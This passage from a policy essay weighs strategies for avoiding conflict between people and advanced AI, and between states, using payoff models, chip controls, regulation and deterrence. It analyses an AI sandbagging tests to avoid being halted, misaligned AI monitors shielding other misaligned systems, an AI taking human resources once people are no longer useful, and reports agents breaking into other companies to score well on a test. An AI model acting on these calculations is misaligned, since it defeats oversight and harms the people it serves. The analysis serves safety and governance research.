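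A ban on deleting AI systems might not help much either. The burden of keeping the ban would fall on people, so the AI would have reason to doubt that it would last. The ban also works only for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to leave an obedient AI at least 1,000 to make rebellion unattractive. They would then keep at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worse, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack.

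Salib and Goldstein recommend many small contracts. Under their proposal, an AI could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged it. It might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could order compensation if either side cheated. Each trade in their model is worth only 3 to each side, but an attack would end all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Rights would also make punishment effective, because an AI that owned property could lose it.

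The calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is less than 0.06% per trade. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. A discount below 0.06% is plausible for an AI that makes thousands of trades a day, but less so if it expects to stop needing people within a few years.

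Trade does not remove the fear of attack either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to think this only about 17% likely. More valuable trade therefore makes peace easier to sustain, but the two sides would still need a way to judge each other's intentions.

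Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, each community could keep producing things the other wanted.

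People might remain useful even if AI became better at every job. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs and needs six minutes to do bookkeeping that takes a person an hour. Doing the bookkeeping would cost the AI $100 in lost earnings, so it would gain by paying the person $50 to do it. Salib and Goldstein think this comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable for a long time. But they concede that if human labour became worthless, an AI would again do better by seizing people's resources. They write that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans". Property rights might even make human labour worthless sooner, since an AI could spend its earnings on robots that replace human workers.

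### How a peaceful deal can leave people worse off

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) asks whether people would be better off under a peaceful deal than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees only that people get at least what they would have if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that outcome much worse than life before AI. People might then accept a deal that was better than conflict but worse than never having built the AI.

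In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people's share is *x* and each unit of resources has productivity *s* in their hands, their wellbeing is:

*1 − e^(−sx)*

Before AI, people had all the resources and productivity was 1, so *sx* was 1 and their wellbeing was 0.632. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 is also 1.

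The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. To get that help, it has to leave people enough to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose this takes 5% of all resources. An AI with an independence of 0.5 would produce half its full output if it took everything. If it left people 30% and kept their help, it would produce 70%, so it would rather share. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most one minus its independence. Both sides can therefore gain from a deal only if:

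*independence < 1 − the larger of the two shares that people need*

The two shares here are 0.05 to sustain human labour and 0.2 to restore people's earlier wellbeing, so independence has to be below 0.8. The next table shows the most that an AI would be willing to give people in exchange for their help:

| AI's independence | Largest share it would give people | People's wellbeing with that share (0.632 before AI) |
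|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.632 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.393 |

At an independence of 0.9, even the best deal leaves people about 38% worse off than before AI, although resources have become five times as productive.

The condition depends on how much of the work behind AI, such as making chips and running power stations, still requires people, and not on how capable the AI is. An AI that became ten times as capable would produce ten times as much both with and without human help, so people's contribution would be the same fraction of its output. Economic growth helps because people then need a smaller share of resources. If resources became 20 times as productive, people would need only 5% of them and the limit would rise to 0.95. But a fully independent AI would lose by leaving any resources to people and would gain nothing in return.

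Below the limit, a good deal for people is possible but not certain. Suppose people would lose 40% of their earlier wellbeing in a conflict, and the AI is patient and skilled enough to dictate terms. It would offer them barely more than the remaining 60%, even if it depended on them completely.

People could also gain leverage by threatening to damage the AI. At an independence of 0.9, the AI would give them at most 10% of resources for their help. If they could also destroy 15% of its potential output, it would accept a deal giving them up to 25%, enough to restore their earlier wellbeing. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage they could do stayed the same, the threat would be worth only 1.5% of that output.

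Some people would also have more leverage than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can buy from whichever accepts the least. A small group that controlled the only supply of advanced chips might do very well while most people became worse off, and the population's average wellbeing might not reflect this.

Once people have no leverage, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. If the AI can always find a use for more resources, the required alignment approaches perfection as its capability grows. With the fivefold productivity in the example, a fully independent AI that dictates terms must give human wellbeing a weight of about 84% when it can produce 10 units of what it wants from all resources, and about 98% when it can produce 100. These percentages depend on how Mohseni measures the two sides' payoffs, but the upward trend does not. An AI whose goals need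 only limited resources would need to care much less.

In the model, Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of work that only people can do kept appearing, exchange could protect people for much longer. But AI companies are trying to automate as much work as they can, so it would be risky to count on such work continuing to appear.

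### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need people might also have little reason to hurt them. Matthew Barnett makes this argument in a discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024), which supports legal rights for AI. As AI takes over more of the economy, he writes, harming people will become easier but less important. Hunter-gatherers today have so little power that they rarely interfere with anyone else's plans, so hardly anyone has a motive to attack them.

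Barnett recognises that wild animals are a less comforting comparison, since people destroy their habitats without meaning them harm. He expects people to fare better because they can negotiate, trade and perhaps enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also develop norms that protect weaker agents, because their own successors will one day be stronger than they are.

Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But an AI with open-ended goals would want their land, energy and materials, and could outbid them for these without a war. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, generally expects people to keep well-paid jobs, but he makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, because starving people to make more AI might then be profitable. Most of the horse and mule population in the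 United States similarly disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals. Farmers and states also took most of the land of hunter-gatherers, even where the hunter-gatherers posed little threat. Barnett gives a good reason to doubt that an independent AI would set out to exterminate people, but a much weaker reason to expect that it would leave them enough to live on.

One reader objected that as people grew weaker, negotiation would turn into extortion, and the AI would eventually offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett replied that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if it had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. In Mohseni's model, however, more wealth matters only if people receive enough of it.

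Even a comfortable retirement could be a serious loss if people could no longer correct the AI or decide their own future. Mohseni shows that if people value this control enough, even an AI with modest goals has to care about them to some extent before it will accept correction.

### Which peace tools still work

Promises could be more credible with AI than between states in one respect, because researchers may learn to check an AI's intentions directly, which governments cannot do with each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, among the ways to make an AI's commitments verifiable. Developers might then pay an AI for its labour, or for a promise not to sabotage alignment research, and check that it meant to keep its word.

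In Mohseni's model, people halt AI development if they expect a later, stronger AI to give them a worse deal than they have now, even when both sides could gain from continuing. If the AI could make a credible promise to divide the gains fairly, people would no longer have that reason to halt. The promise would have to hold even if the AI later became able to outwit its enforcers, so people would need to secure it while they could still stop development. If developers made the promise binding by training the AI to keep it, they would be relying on alignment.

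Courts and other dispute procedures can also be used between people and AI systems, as with Salib and Goldstein's contracts. These contracts can work even if the AI is not aligned, as long as a court can take property or computing time from an AI that breaks the rules. If AI systems became too strong for human authorities, another AI would have to enforce the judgments, and people would then depend on that AI being aligned. The peace treaty that Draper and Carayannis want a superintelligence to sign has the same weakness.

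Exchanging information is harder, because an AI may do badly on a test on purpose. If people would halt any system that proved highly capable, even a well-intentioned AI might hide its abilities to continue its work. Suppose an AI gains 10 units of value from continuing and loses 5 by hiding its abilities. If testers detect 30% of attempts, the average gain from hiding is 7, which is more than the loss, so the AI will hide them. If they detect 60%, the average gain is only 4, and the AI has no reason to try. Mohseni therefore advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone. A ceiling on capability like Plan A's could create this incentive, whereas a limit on computing power would not depend on how the AI performed in a test.

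Monitoring has to be strong enough to offset the advantage of selfish behaviour. Suppose aligned AI systems leave people 20% of resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and therefore spread faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of what they have, those systems lose 25% on average, which is more than aligned systems give up, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, misaligned monitors will leave other misaligned systems unpunished, and misaligned systems will take over once they make up more than 20% of the population. An international inspectorate that used AI to monitor AI would therefore need monitors from outside the population it was inspecting.

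## How these tools compare with other strategies

Hotlines, inspections and treaties compete for money and political attention with other plans for surviving advanced AI. Governments could regulate their own companies or threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. One government could also try to stay far ahead of the others. Companies could slow down voluntarily, and researchers could concentrate on making AI systems safe, whatever governments do. Many people support more than one of these plans, but some make others harder to carry out.

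| Strategy | Main danger it addresses | What it assumes about rivals | How soon it could work | How it fails | Effect on trust between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict prevention and institutions | War, racing, and poor cooperation in an emergency | They would accept restraint if others did too | Months for a hotline, years for inspectors | One side expects to win outright, or cheats | Builds it |
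| Threat of sabotage | One state gaining overwhelming power, or losing control of AI while trying | They can see a dangerous project and would dare to attack it | At once, if the threat is believable | An attack escalates | Mostly harmful, but may get inspectors admitted |
| Winning a lead | A hostile government building powerful AI first | They will not hold back and cannot easily catch up | Months for chip controls | Rivals copy the technology, make their own chips or attack | Harmful, unless the leader offers a deal |
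| Domestic regulation | Careless developers | Foreign developers will not gain too much from the delay | Weeks under existing powers, years for new laws | Unreliable tests, or developers outside the law's reach | Mildly helpful |
| Voluntary pacing | Racing between companies | Competitors will slow down too | Days or weeks | One company speeds up again | Uncertain |
| Alignment work first | Misalignment | Developers everywhere will adopt methods that work | Unknown | Methods fail on stronger systems | Helpful if shared |

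### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

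The attacks could start with spies finding out what a project was doing. Hackers or blackmailed employees might then secretly sabotage the training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that failed, a government could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The defender has few good options. A large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

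Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, so states need only recognise it rather than spend years negotiating treaties. If they are right, this is a great advantage over most of the institutions that peace researchers study. The argument also depends on very little goodwill, because even a government that cared nothing for humanity would want to avoid being dominated by a rival.

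This form of deterrence requires governments to be willing to attack a nuclear power. Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks and colleagues are at the high end of the range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, while Burdette and colleagues are at the low end. If Burdette's team is right, the threat may not be believable enough to deter anyone. The historical cases are mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet did real damage, but to a much weaker country without nuclear weapons.

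The threat also works only if rivals can see each other's projects. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that a project's security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign spies and saboteurs. Companies are trying to improve their security against all intruders. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Such protection is sensible against theft, but under MAIM it would also make a rival less sure it could stop the project in time.

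### Whether sabotage threats enforce an agreement or start a war

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government facing sabotage has a good reason to admit inspectors, since an attack might otherwise hit data centres that only serve ordinary customers. They also suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could examine code on site and report only whether the project was allowed.

Threats and inspections could support each other. Suppose, for example, that a government would lose 100 if a rival overpowered it. Sabotage would certainly stop the rival's project but would carry a 10% chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 200. The average loss from sabotage is therefore 20, so the government would attack a suspicious data centre if it thought the centre was more than 20% likely to be a secret bid for dominance.

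If a government attacks whenever it sees a 25% chance that its rival is running a forbidden project, three times out of four it hits a harmless site. Suppose the rival admits inspectors who would find such a project 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government's estimate falls to about 12%, and it holds back. The threat of attack gives the rival a reason to admit inspectors, and the inspection can prevent a mistaken attack.

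The same example shows how threats could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so they never need missiles. Suppose such an attack had only a 2% chance of starting a war. The government's average loss from attacking would fall to 4, so it would attack at any suspicion above 4%. The clean inspection report would no longer be enough to stop it. Safer forms of sabotage could therefore make sabotage much more frequent and reassurance harder.

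Secrecy also undermines deterrence, which depends on both sides knowing that sabotage will follow a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, but they also value attacks that look like ordinary hardware faults. A developer that expected such attacks might blame a foreign government for every failed training run. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September would then be harder to use, because each side would have a good reason to lie about what it had done. Tampering with a model's training might also leave the developer with a system it understood less well.

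Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with supporters of treaties mainly about whether agreements can last without force. *Superintelligence Strategy* says states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force, partly because armed forces want abilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would forbid. In the superpowers' arms control agreements, however, each side usually threatened only to resume building weapons. That threat is milder than bombing a data centre and could be enough while neither side is close to overwhelming power. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments might move from sabotage threats to an agreement with verification, and ask whether sharing the benefits of AI could help them do so.

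Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks what states could do to earn such trust. Costly signals of restraint might not convince a rival completely, but in the example above they would only have to keep its suspicion below 20%.

### Winning a lead

Another strategy is to keep democracies ahead of autocracies in AI. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's account of his essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not "build AI first". This strategy is meant to counter a government that would use AI to repress its own people or dominate others, and it assumes that such a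 government will not hold back voluntarily.

Barnett and Scher describe a US National Project to control AI worldwide, which is very different from leading by a few months, and list seven things that would have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep advanced AI away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from seizing power at home. If each had an 80% chance of going right, independently of the others, the whole project would have about a 21% chance of succeeding. These odds are invented, but the project clearly needs most of its parts to be very reliable.

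Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose such a project because they think Beijing would attack or sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. China could watch the project's data centres by satellite, and much of the research staff would probably be Chinese nationals.

Chip controls are the main practical tool for keeping a lead, since China still depends partly on American-designed chips. Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting chips in foreign data centres. A US rule now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026), if the Chinese developer Moonshot lost all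 access to rented chips abroad, it would expect to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. Chip controls may therefore work much faster than a treaty.

They do not stop a follower from learning from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

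Distillation is not itself illegal, though American developers' terms restrict using it to build competing models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a call to crack down on the largest operations and an assurance that Anthropic had never sought to ban freely downloadable models. If distillation matters as much as the American official believes, chip controls will preserve less of a lead than their supporters hope. During a pause, a follower that can copy quickly would also need less time to catch up in secret.

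### Whether chip controls help or prevent a deal

Supporters can argue that chip controls give the United States more time to test its AI systems. If it led by 18 months instead of six, it could spend a year on testing and still be ahead. In Gan's model of a pause, an equally equipped follower could catch up too quickly for cooperation to begin, which is another reason to want a gap in computing power.

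But the time is useful only if somebody uses it to work on safety. Anthropic's closest competitors are other American companies, and a longer lead over China doesn't slow them. Without a law or an agreement between those companies, they might use the extra year to race each other. This is a good reason for Amodei to combine chip controls with domestic rules.

A large lead could also leave the United States uninterested in a deal. Suppose control over the future is worth 100, a race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing, and an agreement to slow down reduces that chance to 5%. The table shows the share of the 100 the United States would need for both countries to prefer an agreement to a race.

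| Chance that the United States wins the race, if there is no catastrophe | Smallest share the United States would accept | Largest share China would let it have |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 55% | 46 | 62 |
| 80% | 67 | 83 |

If chip controls raise the American chance of winning from 55% to 80%, both countries can still gain from an agreement, but Washington would no longer accept an equal split. China would have to accept between 17 and 33, and trust a much stronger United States to keep providing it. Chinese leaders might distrust these terms, just as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. If they thought sabotage or war offered more than the 16 they could expect from the race, they might choose one of those instead.

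The reaction to Amodei's first proposals, in September, suggests that this problem is real. He wanted to coordinate with China on safety but also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Beijing had its own reasons to attack the essay, and the controls did not make talks impossible, since it agreed to an official AI dialogue later that month. But it may still refuse limits on its own AI as long as it believes they are meant to keep China behind.

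Washington could reduce this conflict by saying in advance what would end the controls. For instance, it might license more chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. Chips that report their location, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for catching smugglers, could help verify such an arrangement. But the offer becomes less valuable as China learns to make its own chips, and a permanent ban gives it a strong reason to do so. Controls are therefore more useful for getting a deal early, while China still wants American chips.

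### Domestic regulation

A government can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent. In June Amodei called for rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, under which the authorities would block or reverse the release of an AI model that failed safety tests (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and broader measures to pace development. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggests that the government should be able to block training as well as releases.

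If a company produces a new model every four months and the whole wait adds to that time, the cycle would lengthen by 50% to 75%. The real delay would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. Evaluators would have more time to discover that a model was misaligned before it helped build its successor, but they would still need tests that could find the problem.

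*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that these ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the law to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that a big laboratory with one family of models could afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not.

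If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but half from one that brings in $10 million. Lawmakers can solve much of this problem by exempting small companies. According to Lawfare, some bills apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them. Exemptions based on revenue can also be unsafe, because a company with rich investors could train a very dangerous model before it has any revenue. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company and still exempt most small businesses. Sacks's charge is a good reason to look closely at who benefits from a safety rule, but a rule can be needed even if a company profits from it.

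Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills before Congress as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
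| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Companies disagree about how far federal law should override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint from June that would write several state laws into federal law and stop states from making their own. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower override that would let states keep regulating matters such as child safety.

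Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Such decisions can stop a release within days, but they depend on what officials happen to want, and companies cannot plan their safety work around them.

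Domestic rules would help diplomacy. A country that already audits its data centres has records to show foreign inspectors, and a US president without the legal power to make American companies slow down can hardly promise that they will. A law that costs those companies money may also reassure a rival slightly. But it covers only developers within the country's reach, so fear of China remains one of the main arguments against passing it.

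### Voluntary pacing by companies

Companies can slow AI development without waiting for Congress, but *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, though it did not ask for a slowdown itself. It also warned that AI research done by AI might advance faster than people could understand or control. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026. By one later count it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

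A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had paused its own training because of the breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei called for pacing in September, the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

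On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* explains that competition between companies and countries has benefits, but that humanity as a whole has an interest in keeping control.

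OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. But it may miss abilities that matter more, since further training can teach a model to carry out long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards that kind of training.

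The proposal also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A peace researcher would ask about these first. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its best models again in September "at a real competitive cost". That makes the pause a more convincing signal than a speech, but nobody outside the company can easily check how much it gave up.

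Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. That would add at most about 12% to the four-month cycle used earlier, far less than the wait Amodei wants in law. Fudenberg and Koh's race model would predict this difference, because a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that do not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader might like to lock in its position, but it also has the most to lose by stopping.

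Voluntary pacing is probably most useful as a trial. Companies can learn how outside evaluators work in practice, and governments can copy what succeeds. Voluntary pacing does little to reassure other countries, because an American company can reverse its decision at any time and the US government may order it to speed up.

### Technical alignment work first

The most direct response to misalignment is to learn how to build systems that do what people intend. Its supporters can argue that diplomacy addresses only the pressure to race, while a reliable alignment method would make even a racing developer safer. Researchers can begin without a treaty, and other companies can adopt their published methods. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help a company recruit staff and competitors copy those practices. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and says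 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Technical safety research is attractive if the problem can be solved in time, but nobody knows when it will be solved. A method may work on today's systems and fail on more capable ones that behave differently when people test them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, such as making current models follow instructions, from "wicked" ones that keep changing as people work on them. They consider controlling a rapidly improving population of AI systems a wicked problem. If 10,000 copies of an AI researcher sped up progress tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and safety methods would have to change just as quickly.

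Alignment also leaves open whose wishes an AI should follow. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could frighten a rival government as much as an uncontrolled one, because its owner could use it for conquest. Solving alignment might even increase the danger of preventive war by making a decisive strategic advantage look achievable, and governments would still need diplomacy to address that danger.

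Alignment research and conflict prevention mostly support each other, since faster safety research means developers give up less by slowing down, and rivals can safely share much of it. The strongest argument for putting alignment first is that it reduces misalignment even if every negotiation fails. But a company that skips safety work to win the race won't use the results, so someone has to require companies to use them or make it possible to do so without falling behind.

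### MIRI's map of four scenarios

Barnett and Scher compare broader futures than single policies. In the Light-Touch scenario, companies continue with little government interference. In the US National Project, Washington races for control. Under Threat of Sabotage, states slow each other down much as Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In the last scenario, governments build the Off Switch and eventually use it to halt dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger the four scenarios involve:

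| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting world dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |

Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch because it does at least as well as every alternative on all four dangers. They believe that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon and would probably cause extinction. The ranking does not depend on that belief, because the Off Switch still comes out best when loss of control is left out of the comparison.

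The belief matters because a halt would delay new medicines and other benefits. Barnett and Scher say a halt might last for decades. Someone who thought misalignment unlikely could accept every rating in the table and still think a halt wasn't worth the delay.

The ratings also apply to a halt that already works. The difficulty of achieving one appears in a separate list of disadvantages and does not change the risk ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 40% under Light-Touch, 30% under domestic regulation and 5% under a working halt, and that a failed campaign for either policy changes nothing. A campaign for a halt with a 10% chance of success would reduce the overall risk to 36.5%. A campaign for regulation with a 50% chance of success would reduce it slightly more, to 35%, even though a working halt would be far safer than regulation.

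The "low" rating for war seems reasonable if all the major powers join the Off Switch. If one refused, the others would have to either let it continue or attack its data centres, and the risk of war would be much closer to that under Threat of Sabotage. The Off Switch therefore depends partly on conflict prevention to be as safe as Barnett and Scher say it is.

Barnett and Scher do not list regulation, company pacing or hotlines separately. These can appear within several scenarios, and a government preparing an Off Switch can still regulate companies or fund alignment research in the meantime. Their set of scenarios is more useful for identifying futures to avoid than for deciding how to spend additional money.

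### Whether peace work needs more people

80,000 Hours judges problems partly by how neglected they are, because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. It considers war much less neglected than some of its other top problems, because thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks are already trying to prevent it.

If the value of an additional worker is inversely proportional to the number already in the field, a person who joins a field of 5,000 adds a fiftieth as much as one who joins a field of 100. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the risk of great-power conflict is much harder to reduce than more specific risks. These are strong arguments against general support for peace research as a way to make AI safer. Most of that research concerns civil wars, and another study of ceasefires would do little to help officials decide when to report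 a runaway AI agent.

The number of people working on war is a weaker guide to how many can work on war and AI together. 80,000 Hours says that experts who understand both international politics and the risks from advanced AI are "sorely needed". It gives no count, but recent events support the claim. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. The incident channel between the United States and China still has no published thresholds. Writing those thresholds would be equally hard for a diplomat who has never seen an AI agent misbehave and an engineer who has never negotiated with a rival.

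Such people can be scarce and still ineffective, because they could write excellent rules that neither government wants. An alignment researcher, by contrast, can sometimes make progress without persuading a president. Rule writers are most valuable when officials have agreed to talk but lack a workable text, as in the current dialogue, or when a crisis suddenly makes leaders willing to sign one.

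80,000 Hours suggests work such as building expertise in the most dangerous relationships between countries, finding better ways to handle crises, and researching sanctions and deterrence. For AI, the most neglected tasks are probably those that fall between established fields: designing inspections that protect company secrets, deciding which chip controls to trade for access, and working out how a government could tell an accident from sabotage.
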